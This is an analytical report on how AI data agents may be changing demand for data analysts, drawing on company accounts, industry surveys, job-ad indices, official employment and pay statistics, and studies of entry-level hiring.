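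GitHub provides the clearest evidence that requests bypass analysts. It says the number of questions in its data team's Slack channels has "reduced dramatically" and that employees now contact the team only about complicated ones. GitHub gives no number, and it has a reason to make the drop sound large because it sells Copilot, the product behind the agent. If the account is right, GitHub's analysts now get fewer requests, but each one probably takes longer.

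The newsletter Data Analysis Journal describes a case from its writer's own work that once had the opposite result. An internal tool that let business teams fetch data without SQL took more than four months' work, and those teams then needed more of the analysts' time. They wanted to know whether the numbers were right and whether the data answered their question, and the analysts also had to manage access, train people and maintain the tool. A current agent could handle some of those follow-up questions. It would help less with the requests that the newsletter considers typical, such as what to change to earn another $200,000 next month, because these need assumptions and a model as well as data.

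Companies disagree about how far to trust agents to explain why a measure changed. In its published instruction template, Anthropic tells the agent to refer claims about root causes, and recommendations about products and prices, to the team responsible, so a question like "why did northern sales fall?" would go to a person. Meta presents answering such questions as a strength of its agent, which traced a fall in one measure to a recent code change in its first real trial.

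None of the companies has published the size of its data team before and after it introduced its agent. Data Analysis Journal counted at least 30 data scientists and analysts at Anthropic, about 2% of its employees at the time, and found it hiring more. That is evidence against wholesale replacement, but it can't show whether agents reduced the number of analysts the company needs. For example, a data team could grow from 30 to 45 people while the company grew from 1,500 to 3,000 employees, leaving one analyst for every 67 employees instead of one for every 50.

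VentureBeat asked Tang whether the agent's speed worried colleagues after recent layoffs at other technology companies. Tang replied that OpenAI can do much more than before, but still less than it wants to. This implies that the company's demand for analysis is elastic, which may well be true of a fast-growing AI laboratory. An insurer with steady sales and a fixed set of monthly reports might meet its need for analysis much sooner.

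The companies that publish these accounts are also unusual in that they employ many engineers, and several sell the models or tools they describe. A company that abandoned its agent has little reason to write about it, so the published accounts surely overstate how often such projects succeed.

### What data workers and employers report

Surveys cover more companies than these accounts, though companies that sell data or AI products ran all four described here. dbt Labs, which makes software that data teams use to build and document tables, surveys people in the field every year, most recently for *The 2025 State of Analytics Engineering Report* (2025) and the *2026 State of Analytics Engineering Report* (2026). IBM (2025), which sells AI systems and consulting, worked with the research firm Oxford Economics to survey senior data leaders. unitQ used the AI customer-research tool it sells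 to interview people in research jobs, and the Indian news site Ummid reported the results in *AI has reduced research hiring, juniors worst hit* (2026).

| Survey | Who answered, and when | What they reported | What they expected or feared |
|---|---|---|---|
| dbt Labs, 2025 | 459 data workers and managers, October to December 2024 | 80% used AI in their daily work; 40% said headcount had grown | 56% expected AI to help more people explore data themselves |
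| dbt Labs, 2026 | 363 data workers and managers, December 2025 to February 2026 | 36% said their budget had grown, 14% that it had shrunk | 71% worried about wrong data reaching the people who use it |
| IBM, 2025 | 1,700 senior data leaders, July to September 2025 | 77% were struggling to fill key data roles | 83% thought the benefits of AI agents outweighed the risks |
| unitQ, 2026 | 160 research, design and insights professionals | 42% said AI had reduced or slowed hiring, or contributed to unfilled roles | 28% expected early-career researchers to feel the effects first |

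The 80% in the 2025 dbt survey was up from 30% a year earlier. Respondents mostly used AI to write code (70%) and documentation (50%). Only 30% used it to answer plain-language questions about data, and two thirds of those had it write SQL without a semantic layer. So at the end of 2024, most data workers who used AI had an assistant, and few had anything like Anthropic's agent.

In the 2026 report, 72% said they "prioritize" AI-assisted coding. This can't be compared with the 80% who said they used AI, because the question was slightly different. Only 24% gave priority to AI for managing data pipelines, which includes testing and monitoring. Teams therefore seem keener to produce analyses faster than to check them faster, although dbt Labs sells tools for checking and benefits from that conclusion. In the press release, Green (2026) quotes a dbt Labs director as saying that data workers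 now generate most of their analytics code with AI, but the survey figures in the release don't measure this.

The 71% in the 2026 survey measures worry and is weak evidence of how often wrong data gets through. The share who named stakeholders' lack of trust in data as a main problem fell from 33% to 24%, which is some evidence against that worry. Stakeholders may trust the data more because it has improved, or because they find a fluent answer from an agent more convincing than a spreadsheet.

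dbt Labs concludes from the 2025 survey that AI is augmenting data teams and not replacing them. The share of respondents who reported growing headcount did rise from 14% to 40% in a year, but companies were also spending more on data generally after a period of caution. People who had lost their jobs on data teams were less likely to receive the survey or answer it. The sample also contains few analysts in the everyday sense. Seven in ten respondents were not managers, and only 16% of those were data analysts, which makes about 50 people. Most of the others were data engineers or analytics engineers, who build the tables that analysts query. In both years, a majority of respondents said they spent most of their time maintaining or organising data. If agents answer more questions and need better tables to do it, these people could have more work while analysts have less.

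Respondents to IBM's survey reported a growing shortage of skilled data workers. In 2025, 47% named attracting, developing and keeping people with advanced data skills as a top challenge, up from 32% in 2023. The share who said their recruitment and retention delivered the skills they needed fell from 75% to 53% in a year. These answers suggest that demand for some data workers was still strong in late 2025. But respondents could have meant people who build AI systems, and a company can struggle to hire them while cutting the staff who write weekly reports. Employers also report shortages when they offer too little pay.

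unitQ's survey points towards fewer jobs, and it is the only one of the four to ask about AI's effect on hiring directly. Its 42% combines three outcomes: reduced hiring, slower hiring, and roles that went unfilled partly because of AI. A team that postponed one vacancy by a month counts the same as a team that cut half its posts. With 160 respondents, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points either way even if unitQ had chosen them at random. They were also people who study customers through interviews and surveys, so most of them probably do less work with databases than the analysts at GitHub or Meta.

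More than half of unitQ's respondents said the first thing to hand over to AI was execution-heavy work, such as transcribing interviews and sorting open-ended answers. According to Human Resources Director's *AI hiring surge forces employers to rethink workforce plans* (2026), many personnel managers think junior employees will move to validating AI decisions and escalating the ones that need human judgement. The company accounts give some reason to doubt this forecast. At Anthropic, the instructions for agents list the mistakes that a senior analyst would warn about, which a new recruit wouldn't yet know.

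## Vacancies, employment and pay for analysts

National statistics cover many more employers than the company accounts do. In January 2026, employers in the United States were advertising 40% fewer data jobs than in early 2020. Yet the official count of data scientists was about two and a half times as high in May 2025 as in May 2021. Both can be true because advertisements measure recruitment, while the official count measures employment.

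### The fall in advertisements

Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job-search site Indeed, publishes an index of job advertisements for each of many sectors, set to 100 on February 1, 2020, just before the pandemic. At the end of October 2025, the index for data and analytics was 60.4, the lowest of all the sectors. The index was 64.1 for media and communications and 154.0 for civil engineering.

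The trade publication CIO Dive reported that data and analytics job ads had fallen 13% in the year to that date. According to Indeed Hiring Lab's *2025 Q4 US Tech Labor Market Update*, they were still 10.1% lower in late January 2026 than a year earlier. The table converts the published percentages into index values.

| Date | Data and analytics | Software development | All ads |
|---|---|---|---|
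| October 31, 2025 | 60.4 | – | 101.7 |
| January 23, 2026 | 59.9 | 68.2 | 104.4 |
| June 30, 2026 | About 70 or lower | About 73 | 101.0 |

For June, Indeed Hiring Lab described data analysis, marketing and software together as down roughly 30% or more since February 2020. This is too vague to show whether data jobs have recovered at all since January.

The index is a seven-day average of the number of ads on Indeed's site each day, according to Indeed Hiring Lab's *job postings tracker*, so it depends on both how many jobs employers advertise and how long each ad stays up. If a hundred new ads appear each month and each stays up for 60 days, the site shows about 200 at a time. If employers fill the same jobs in 40 days, it shows about 133, which is a third fewer even though the number of jobs hasn't changed.

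Faster hiring may explain some of the 40% drop in job ads. Applications per data job have been rising, and Indeed Hiring Lab suggests that new analysts are still entering the field while laid-off ones look for work. An employer with more applicants may find someone sooner. But for faster hiring to explain the whole drop, ads that used to stay up for 60 days would have to come down after 36. Employers with many applicants can also take their time and be selective.

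Indeed's total for all jobs has closely followed the official survey of job openings, which makes the index more credible. But the survey can't be used to check Indeed's figure for data jobs, because it classifies openings by the employer's industry. For example, it counts an insurer's openings for an analyst and a receptionist as insurance jobs.

### More jobs with fewer vacancies

Some of the growth in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' count of data scientists came from reclassifying people under a new occupation code, but the number of data scientists surely didn't fall the way job ads did.

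Employers recruit both to replace people who leave and to add new jobs, so job ads can be scarce while employment still grows. The table compares a year in a busy job market with a year in a slow one for a hypothetical data department of 100 people.

| | Busy market | Slow market |
|---|---|---|
| People who leave | 25 | 8 |
| New jobs added | 15 | 4 |
| People recruited | 40 | 12 |
| Size at the end of the year | 115 | 104 |

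Recruitment is 70% lower in the slow market, but the department still grows. The American job market has looked much like the right-hand column. *US job postings jumped sharply in September* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that employers have hired slowly for nearly three years while layoffs have stayed historically low. Rugaber calls this low "churn", which means that workers are fairly secure but job seekers have trouble finding work.

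Across the whole economy, employers hired at a monthly rate of 3.4% and laid people off at a rate of 1% in October 2026, while 2.1% of workers quit (Irwin, 2026, *Job openings jump in AI-vulnerable fields*). CIO Dive put unemployment among technology workers at 2.8% in July 2026, compared with 4.1% nationally, although employers cut around 26,000 tech jobs that month. Analysts are only some of these workers, and their unemployment rate may be higher.

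The index also does not adjust for the number of analysts. If there were twice as many as in February 2020, a reading of 60 would mean that ads per analyst had fallen to 30% of their level then. Analysts who have just lost a job may therefore face a worse market than the index implies, though those still employed may have noticed little.

The official count also reacts slowly. The Bureau builds each year's estimate from survey responses collected over three years, so the May 2025 figure includes responses from late 2022, when employers were recruiting much faster. If companies had begun to cut analysts in early 2025, the count would show only part of the decline. The vacancy index would react within weeks, but it would fall whether employers wanted fewer analysts or their analysts had stopped leaving.

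### Job titles and the word "AI"

Indeed assigns ads to sectors by job title, while the Bureau classifies people by the work they do. A change of title can therefore alter Indeed's figures without altering the Bureau's. Suppose a company that used to advertise for ten data scientists a year now advertises for six, plus four "AI engineers" who will do much the same work. Indeed might count those four as software jobs and so record a 40% fall in the company's data ads. The Bureau could still count all ten as data scientists if the company describes their duties as before.

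Employers are probably advertising some data jobs under new titles. *Indeed Data Shows Most Tech Hiring Collapsed*, an article from Interview Query, a company that prepares candidates for data-job interviews, lists analytics engineer, applied scientist and machine-learning analyst as titles employers may be shifting to. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the fall in data-job ads this explains.

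Job ads for data scientists have done better than those for the sector as a whole. They grew 15% over three years, according to Indeed's list of the best jobs for 2026, as quoted by Interview Query. If that is right, the losses fell mostly on other job titles in the sector, probably including data analysts and people who produce regular reports. That would fit the theory that automation threatens jobs made up of a few routine tasks before it threatens broader ones.

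The 15% may overstate the growth in job ads for data scientists, however. Indeed's list also gives their ads as a share of all ads, 958 per million. If the 15% is the growth in that share, the number of ads grew by less than 15% or even fell, because the total number of ads was shrinking.

Toptal's *High-skilled Job Report for Q2 2026* also describes strong demand for some data scientists. Toptal, a marketplace for freelance experts, calculates a score from job listings, pay and hiring for roles that require at least five years' experience. The score for data science rose 14% in a year, compared with 3% for developers. Higher pay could have raised the score without any extra jobs. Toptal also benefits when companies believe these experts are scarce, because it earns money by supplying them.

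Indeed Hiring Lab found AI-related terms in 45% of data and analytics job ads in December 2025, the highest share of any sector it analysed, compared with 15% in marketing and 9% in human resources. But its keywords include "data science" and "machine learning" as well as "generative AI" and "large language models", so an ad that asks for a degree in data science counts even if the job is to forecast demand with a ten-year-old method.

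The 45% therefore doesn't show that nearly half of analysts' new jobs involve data agents. The other 55% is more informative, because those ads contained none of the keywords, not even "data science". Many of those jobs probably consist of queries, reports and dashboards.

The same keywords also affect the trend over time. The number of ads mentioning AI nearly tripled between February 2020 and March 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and most of that growth came from machine learning and modelling jobs. Ads for those jobs then declined, but mentions of AI rose again from mid-2023 as employers began to ask for generative AI skills. By June 2026, 5.9% of all ads mentioned AI, up from a peak of 3.3% in 2022. The increase includes both new jobs and existing jobs that employers now describe differently.

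### Pay

Median pay for American data scientists rose by 19% between May 2021 and May 2025. Consumer prices rose by about 19% over the same four years, so the typical data scientist could buy about as much in 2025 as in 2021, even though the number of jobs more than doubled.

This doesn't match either pattern in Autor and Thompson's model of expertise, in which accounting clerks became fewer and better paid while inventory clerks became more numerous and worse paid. Particular kinds of analyst might match more closely, but the official category doesn't separate them. The figures also end before most companies had data agents.

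Newer figures on advertised pay are weaker. Interview Query quotes a 3% fall in data scientists' advertised pay over three years. Across all jobs, advertised pay rose 2.4% in the year to June 2026, less than the 3.5% rise in prices, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. Data scientists may therefore have done worse than average.

Median pay can also rise without anyone getting a raise. Suppose five analysts earn $80,000, $90,000, $100,000, $110,000 and $120,000, so the median is $100,000. If the two lowest-paid leave and the company doesn't replace them, the median becomes $110,000. Median pay in a profession that recruits fewer beginners could therefore rise for a while because its members have become more experienced on average.

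### What the official projection assumes

The Bureau's latest projection for data scientists is 34.6% growth by 2035, almost the same as the 34% in its 2024 to 2034 edition. Articles on careers in data often quote these figures as a reason for optimism. Interview Query repeats a forecast of over 400% growth in the next decade for data scientists and data analysts. That is about twelve times the Bureau's figure, and may be a ratio between two growth rates mistaken for a growth rate.

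The Bureau first projects the labour force and the size of the economy, then each industry's output and the number of workers needed to produce it. It then divides each industry's workers among occupations, starting from their current shares and adjusting those shares where its staff expect technology or business practices to change them.

Suppose-style figures for a hypothetical insurance industry illustrate the calculation. The industry has a million workers, of whom 10,000 are data scientists. If it grows by 3.5%, the Bureau's figure for all occupations, and data scientists keep their 1% share, their number will rise to 10,350. For their number to grow by 34.6%, to 13,460, their share has to rise to 1.3%. In this example, nine tenths of the growth comes from the last step, the expected rise in the share. The real proportion may be lower if data scientists are concentrated in fast-growing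 industries.

AI affects the projection mainly through that share. It could raise the share because companies that build data agents need people to define measures and test answers, or lower it because agents can answer managers' questions without a data scientist. The Bureau's staff can allow for both effects, but their method extends past trends, so the projection would probably reflect a fall in the share several years late.

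Even if the projection is right, the number of analyst jobs will grow much more slowly than it has in recent years. Growth of 34.6% from the May 2025 count would add about 91,000 jobs in ten years, or 9,000 a year. The official count rose by about 39,000 a year between 2021 and 2025, though reclassification inflated that figure. An extra 9,000 jobs a year would leave little room for many new graduates and laid-off analysts.

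### Over-hiring and interest rates

Vacancies began to fall before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Indeed's index for all jobs reached roughly 160 in early 2022, and the official job openings rate peaked at 7.5% in March. Indeed Hiring Lab notes that vacancies in the occupations most exposed to AI were also falling before ChatGPT's release. The language models of 2022 also could not have done an analyst's work, so something else started the decline.

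Rising interest rates are one likely cause. The US Federal Reserve raised its main rate from near zero in March 2022 to above 5% by mid-2023. Data projects often cost money years before they earn any. Suppose a project costs $1 million now and brings in $1.1 million three years later. A company that borrows the money at 1% repays about $1.03 million and makes a profit. At 5% it would repay about $1.16 million and make a loss, so it cancels the project and doesn't hire the analysts.

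The other likely cause is over-hiring during the pandemic boom. Laura Ullrich, an economist at Hiring Lab, told CIO Dive that it explains part of the slowdown in tech hiring. When few employees leave, companies take longer to shed the extra staff. If a company needed 100 analysts and hired 130, and 10% of them left each year without being replaced, it would be back to 100 in about two and a half years. If only 5% left each year, it would take about five years. At that rate, a company that over-hired in early 2022 could still be advertising no analyst jobs in 2026.

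In January 2026, job ads for data and analytics were 40.1% below their February 2020 level. Software ads were down 31.8%, and ads in two categories of IT work were down 32.2% and 35.2%. Most of the drop in data and analytics was therefore shared with other technical jobs, which fits well with over-hiring and interest rates as causes. It doesn't rule out AI, since software and IT work are also highly exposed to it.

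Ullrich thinks AI didn't cause the bust but may be slowing the recovery. The timing supports the first claim. The second is harder to test because it requires estimating how many data jobs employers would be advertising now if AI had not improved. The closest estimate, from the Federal Reserve economists, is that AI has slowed job growth for software engineers.

### Software jobs recovered first

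The two general explanations account less well for what happened next, when software and data job ads began to move in different directions. In *AI and Job Postings* (2026), Guillermo Gallacher of Indeed Hiring Lab reports that software ads rose by almost 15% between late February 2025, when Anthropic launched Claude Code, and June 2026, while total job ads fell by 7%. Data ads were still falling at double-digit rates in January 2026, when software ads had levelled off.

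The 15% rise depends a good deal on the starting date. FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's data site, republishes Indeed's figures. Its *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States* (2026) shows the software index rising 9%, from 66.04 on February 7, 2025 to 72.14 on May 1, 2026. Gallacher's series ends at almost the same level, about 72.5, so most of the difference must come from a dip later in February 2025 or from revisions to the data. Software ads did rebound, but from a low point, and they were still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level.

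Gallacher found that occupations more exposed to generative AI generally lost more of their vacancies between May 2022 and May 2026. In the last year of that period, however, vacancies tended to recover more in the more exposed occupations. Gallacher suggests that AI may be moving from destroying jobs to creating them.

Neither relationship is adjusted for other differences between occupations. Many exposed jobs are in technology, which boomed in 2021, so over-hiring alone could explain the first result. The second could partly be a rebound from a low base. A six-point rise in a sector's index means 10% growth in ads if the index starts at 60, but 4% if it starts at 150. Sectors that fell furthest will often show the largest percentage gains once hiring stabilises, whether or not AI helps them.

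The types of jobs behind the software rebound are better evidence that AI played a part. Between May 2025 and May 2026, 37% of the increase in software job ads came from jobs with AI in the title, and 71% from senior roles (some jobs are both). Employers were apparently recruiting people to build AI products or direct coding agents, which is the kind of new work that Acemoglu and Restrepo's theory predicts. Over-hiring and interest rates don't explain this pattern.

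Software's share of all job ads has also risen in most of the large, developed economies that Hiring Lab compared, except Germany and France. The increases are most consistent in English-speaking countries, and Hiring Lab suggests that companies there adopted coding agents earlier. A recovery in several countries at once is hard to attribute to American policy. However, software's share can rise because other ads fall, and earlier adoption may not explain the differences between countries, since German companies could buy the same agents as British ones.

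Data jobs lagged behind software jobs in recovering, although analysts also write code and their work is about as exposed to AI. If AI helped software jobs recover, one possible reason data jobs lagged is that agents let people bypass analysts more easily than developers. A manager who gets last month's sales from an agent needs no further help, but an app the manager builds with a coding agent may need a developer to keep it secure and running once customers depend on it.

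Demand for analysis may also be less elastic than demand for software, since companies can sell additional software but use most analysis internally.

A third possibility is that part of the recovery in data work is counted as software work. A company that wants someone to build and test its data agent may well advertise for an AI engineer, and a former data scientist may get the job. This would help data scientists who can do such work, but not analysts who mainly write reports.

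Agents may also affect data jobs later than software jobs. Claude Code was available from February 2025, whereas OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic described their internal data agents only in 2026, and many companies still lack the agreed definitions that such agents need. Any resulting rise or fall in analyst vacancies would come after companies adopt agents. Current figures therefore can't show which will happen.

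Each explanation predicts a different trend in job ads. If bypassing is the main cause, ads for reporting jobs should keep falling even as companies hire more people in other technical roles. If the cause is renaming, the lost data scientist ads should reappear under AI titles with similar duties, which a researcher could check by comparing the text of old and new ads. If data jobs are only lagging, ads should rise across the whole sector during 2027, including those with no AI in the title.

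The latest official figures are more encouraging for office work as a whole. Job openings rose to 7.5 million in September 2026, with the largest increase in professional and business services. Irwin reports that they rose by another 214,000 in October. Openings increased by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, but fell overall in the rest of the economy. Irwin notes that both industries seem to be among the most vulnerable to AI.

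Banks, insurers and consulting firms employ many analysts, but they employ far more people in other jobs, and monthly figures for single industries are erratic. The increase also came despite a rise in interest rates since the summer. Rugaber quotes the labour economist Nicole Bachaud, who expects higher rates to hold back hiring. If openings in these industries keep rising but ads for data jobs don't, the state of the economy will become a less convincing explanation for the shortage of data jobs.

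## Junior analysts and entry-level hiring

Employers advertise far fewer data jobs than in 2020, and the drop may have been larger for beginners than for experienced analysts. At the homeware company, a new analyst would refresh the weekly report, write the `orders` query and remove the test transactions. A senior analyst would find out what the director meant by "sales", notice the double counting and answer the insurer. Agents can now do much of the beginner's work, so a company could stop hiring beginners and give its senior analysts agents instead. Some economists call this kind of change seniority-biased, because it replaces beginners' work and makes experts more productive.

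In experiments on data tasks, AI often helped novices most, so a beginner with an agent might do work that used to need a more expensive analyst. The claim that companies will replace juniors first therefore assumes that beginners mainly lack domain judgement, which agents can't easily supply. If beginners mainly lack technical skill, agents could make them more attractive to employers.

### The payroll study

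The best-known evidence on young workers comes from ADP, which runs payroll for more than 26 million employees of American companies. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's records to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of companies from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by Eloundou and colleagues' middle exposure score, based on GPT-4's ratings, and compares people of the same age in more and less exposed jobs.

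Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose about 10% in the other three. By the end, young people's employment in the exposed jobs was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other jobs. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and employment of all ages in the most exposed group grew about 4%, compared with 6% overall.

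The first version of the study, in August 2025, reported a relative fall of 13%, and a later revision reported 16%. Both figures came from comparing more and less exposed jobs within the same company, so a company that cut all its staff equally would not count as evidence about AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now emphasise the simpler comparison, which gave a 15% shortfall in July 2025. On that measure, the gap widened by four percentage points in about a year, not six.

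Companies reduced their young staff by hiring fewer people. Young workers in jobs exposed to AI didn't leave or lose them more often than before. Base pay hardly differed between more and less exposed jobs, though the records leave out bonuses and shares.

The losses were largest in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to Claude. In occupations where people mostly work alongside it, employment held steady or grew, especially for older workers. This difference is the study's best evidence that AI is involved in the losses, but it is hard to apply to analysts because Anthropic's records leave out any checking people do outside the conversation.

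### Timing, interest rates and degrees

Two Google economists, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), argue in *Looking for the Ladder* that rising interest rates explain the pattern better than AI does. Job ads in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT came out. Almost half of the fall in the number of young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. OpenAI had opened ChatGPT to other companies' software only that March, and it didn't release its version for large organisations until August. Few companies could have rebuilt their work around a chatbot by June. Google sells AI, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the dates are easy to check.

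*Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) finds that the decline became significant only in 2024 when jobs are compared within the same company. The paper accepts that other causes explain at least some of the earlier fall.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reject the explanation based on interest rates. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite a 2020 study of how monetary policy affects different occupations, which found that rate rises hurt workers whose tasks are easy to automate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data from the same study to show that jobs exposed to AI are, on average, less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and hardly exposed to AI. The gap also kept widening after rates peaked. But the 2020 study used rate changes from before the pandemic, which mostly affected industries that make goods, so it may understate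 what the 2022 rises did to office jobs.

The table shows how the gap changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for other differences between occupations. Each figure compares employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most and least exposed groups, for companies with records since 2018.

| Adjusted for | Gap in growth, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 percentage points |
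| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 (could be due to chance) |

Adjusting for degrees halves the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that this adjustment may remove some of AI's real effect, because AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn from courses and textbooks. But graduates may also have had trouble for other reasons, such as disrupted studies during the pandemic. In occupations where more than 70% of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell overall, and by similar amounts regardless of exposure to AI. Most analysts work in occupations that require a degree, so this finding makes it hard to apply the 19% figure to them.

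Under each of five alternative measures of AI exposure, including Microsoft's scores from Copilot conversations, young people's employment fell by 10–13% in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed ones.

The pandemic complicates all these comparisons. Exposed jobs boomed in 2020, and the most exposed group gained about 13 points on the least exposed one. It has since lost about 30 points, and roughly 13 of those only reversed the boom. The other 17 left young workers in exposed jobs in a worse relative position than in 2018 and 2019, which a return to normal can't explain.

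The comparison within companies has become less reliable since the first version. With the original rules for choosing companies, the estimated fall in the most exposed group is now about 5%, less than half its earlier size, and could be due to chance. The fall in the second most exposed group is still about 12%. With looser rules, both falls are statistically significant. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) says this raises "legitimate questions" about how much of the pattern AI caused.

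### Companies that adopted AI

Hosseini and Lichtinger used résumés and job ads from 2015 to 2025 to compare American companies that adopted generative AI with those that didn't, according to a summary by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues. After 2023, the adopters hired markedly fewer juniors. Their senior employment continued to grow, and people didn't leave at a higher rate.

This closely fits the seniority-biased account, but companies choose whether to adopt AI. One that wants to cut costs might buy AI tools and freeze graduate recruitment at the same time without one decision causing the other. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise this problem, and add that adoption is hard to measure and that companies may change their hiring before adopting AI.

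Danish evidence conflicts with the American result. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite a 2025 study by Humlum and Vestergaard, who found no change in job creation at workplaces that adopted AI. Early-career employment also fell in Denmark, but AI didn't account for the decline. The Danish study predates most companies' use of agents, so its findings may have little bearing on hiring now.

Results for whole industries also differ. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), Tucker found that early-career hiring fell in American industries exposed to AI just after ChatGPT's release, although some of the trend may have begun earlier. Johnston and Makridis found that exposed sectors gained jobs. Both findings can be true, since an industry can grow by keeping and adding experienced staff while hiring fewer beginners.

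### Advertisements for beginners and for experienced staff

In New York City, ads for entry-level "computer and mathematical" jobs have fallen 49% since 2022, according to the non-profit Center for an Urban Future. Wilkins (2026) reports the figure in *AI Really Is Eviscerating Entry-Level Jobs, New Data Shows*, but cautions that tech companies were also reversing their pandemic hiring. Hiring was near its peak in 2022, so starting from that year makes the fall look larger. The fall is evidence that beginners suffered most only if ads for experienced staff fell less.

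Ireland's Labour Market Pulse survey also points to fewer openings for beginners. The Irish Times' *Entry-level hiring in AI-augmented sectors drops by 16%* (2026) reported the result in October. The 16% covers all entry-level hires in those sectors, including receptionists, sales staff and analysts.

Experienced staff in France also appear to be losing openings. *AI and employment* (Gibson, November 2026) reported a growing fall in vacancies in the occupations most at risk from AI. Its figures come from AI-LERT, an indicator published by the credit insurer Coface and a French research institute, the Observatory for Threatened and Emerging Jobs (OEM). The indicator uses vacancies registered with France's public employment service and compares occupations within the same sector. In the third quarter of 2026, each additional 10 percentage points of exposure to AI went with 12.4% lower growth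 in vacancies since ChatGPT's release.

The slowdown was about 14% for jobs that ask for less than a year's experience, 19.4% for one to two years, about 14% for two to four years, and 16% for more than four years. These differences could be due to chance. Germany and Sweden had similar overall falls, of 10.8% and 10.2%. Coface and the OEM don't claim that AI caused the falls, though they found no such relationship before ChatGPT. Coface says the exposure scores measure what AI could technically automate, not net job losses.

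The French result doesn't necessarily contradict the American payroll study, which found a gap only among the young. An equal cut in hiring at every level can produce that gap because workers age. Iscenko and Curto Millet give the example of an occupation with the same number of workers at every age from 22 to 65. Suppose there are 100 workers of each age and employers hire nobody for a year. The group aged 22 to 25 loses the 100 people who turn 26 and gains no new 22-year-olds, so it shrinks from 400 to 300, a 25% drop. The group aged 26 to 30 also loses 100 people, but the 100 who turn 26 replace them, so its size doesn't change.

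A general cut in recruitment, which shows up first among the youngest workers, may explain some or all of the fall in entry-level hiring. Iscenko and Curto Millet found support for this in American job ads. Junior and senior openings in occupations exposed to AI fell roughly in parallel from spring 2022, and junior ads stabilised sooner.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that companies cut hiring of young people in exposed jobs by more than ageing can explain, and didn't do the same for older workers. They found a similar gap among people aged 18 to 21 and in jobs that don't require a degree. People in those groups start work at similar ages whether or not their jobs are exposed, so ageing should affect exposed and unexposed jobs about equally.

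Employers can also make jobs harder for beginners to get without advertising fewer of them. LISER's *How AI reshapes skill demand in European firms* (2026), a study of 75 million job ads from Belgium, France, Germany and Luxembourg, found that employers increasingly asked for judgement, decision-making and leadership together with data and prediction skills. The number of ads in exposed occupations rose over the study period, but that period ended in 2023, and the French decline began only in the third quarter of that year.

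### Evidence about analysts themselves

None of these studies has separate results for junior data analysts or data scientists. ADP's records use 2010 occupation codes, which don't include one for data scientists. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates the payroll results monthly, has separate results for four occupations: software developers, customer service representatives, stock clerks and home health aides. ADP divides its occupation codes into more than 7,000 standardised job titles, so researchers could probably produce a series for data analysts by age.

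The closest occupations in the payroll study are market research analysts, in the most exposed group, and financial and management analysts, in the second most exposed. Young people's employment fell overall in these groups, but each contains very different jobs. The first also includes receptionists, and young market research analysts could have done much better or worse than young receptionists. The second also includes sales managers and lawyers.

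Two checks make it more plausible that the pattern extends to analysts. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out all computer occupations, the gap for young workers barely changed, so software developers alone don't explain it. They also compared ADP's figures with a large government survey for 2022 to 2024. Across the whole economy, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was about 2 points in the survey and 13 in ADP's data. In professional services, information and finance, which employ many analysts, the two sources nearly agreed, at 21 and 23 points. The survey's low overall figure came mainly from education, health care and public administration.

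Cottrill Research's *New Measures for Examining AI's Impact on Labor Markets* reports that Anthropic found no effect on unemployment in the occupations with the highest observed exposure, which include market research and financial analysts. Anthropic did find early signs that hiring of people aged 22 to 25 in these occupations had slowed slightly. This group is closer to analysts than the payroll study's broad groups, although most of its occupations involve other kinds of work.

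Evidence about data jobs usually isn't broken down by seniority. Cedefop, the European Union's agency for vocational training, lists database specialists among the occupations whose share of online job ads has fallen most since late 2022. These specialists design and run databases, which analysts mostly only query, and the falling share doesn't show whether the decline was in jobs for beginners or experts.

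Unemployment figures that separate out young workers don't separate out analysts, so they don't measure unemployment among junior analysts. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, reports a Goldman Sachs analysis that found higher unemployment among early-career tech workers than among tech workers in general. But young people usually have higher unemployment. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite a rate of 7.4% for all Americans aged 22 to 27, compared with about 4% for all workers.

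New analysts have probably had more trouble finding jobs since 2022, as other young office workers have. The size of the effect is unknown, as is the share caused by AI agents. Companies were already hiring few beginners in 2024, when most had no agent that could do a beginner's work.

### Learning the business without the routine work

Routine work also trains analysts. The analyst in the Duluth case added `is_current` to the query because of an earlier mistake, and knew about `sales_daily` because colleagues remembered the change of supplier. An analyst who never cleans a table or reconciles a total may take longer to learn which figures to distrust. BCG's consultants learned no data science after an afternoon with ChatGPT, but an afternoon is too short to test how people learn a job.

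*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) describes how a technology that does beginners' work and helps experts can eventually reduce the supply of expertise it depends on. Beginners become experts partly by working beside experts, so if the most productive companies stop hiring beginners, fewer people learn from the best mentors. The technology would be purely beneficial if the supply of experts stayed the same.

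A cut in junior hiring could take years to cause a shortage of senior analysts. Take a hypothetical data team that has 20 senior analysts and loses two a year. It hires four juniors a year, and half of them leave before they become senior after four years, so the number of seniors stays at 20. If the team halved its junior hiring in 2023, it would still gain two seniors a year until 2027, then gain only one a year while losing two. It would have saved on junior salaries for four years before it noticed a shortage, and its managers might by then have moved to other jobs.

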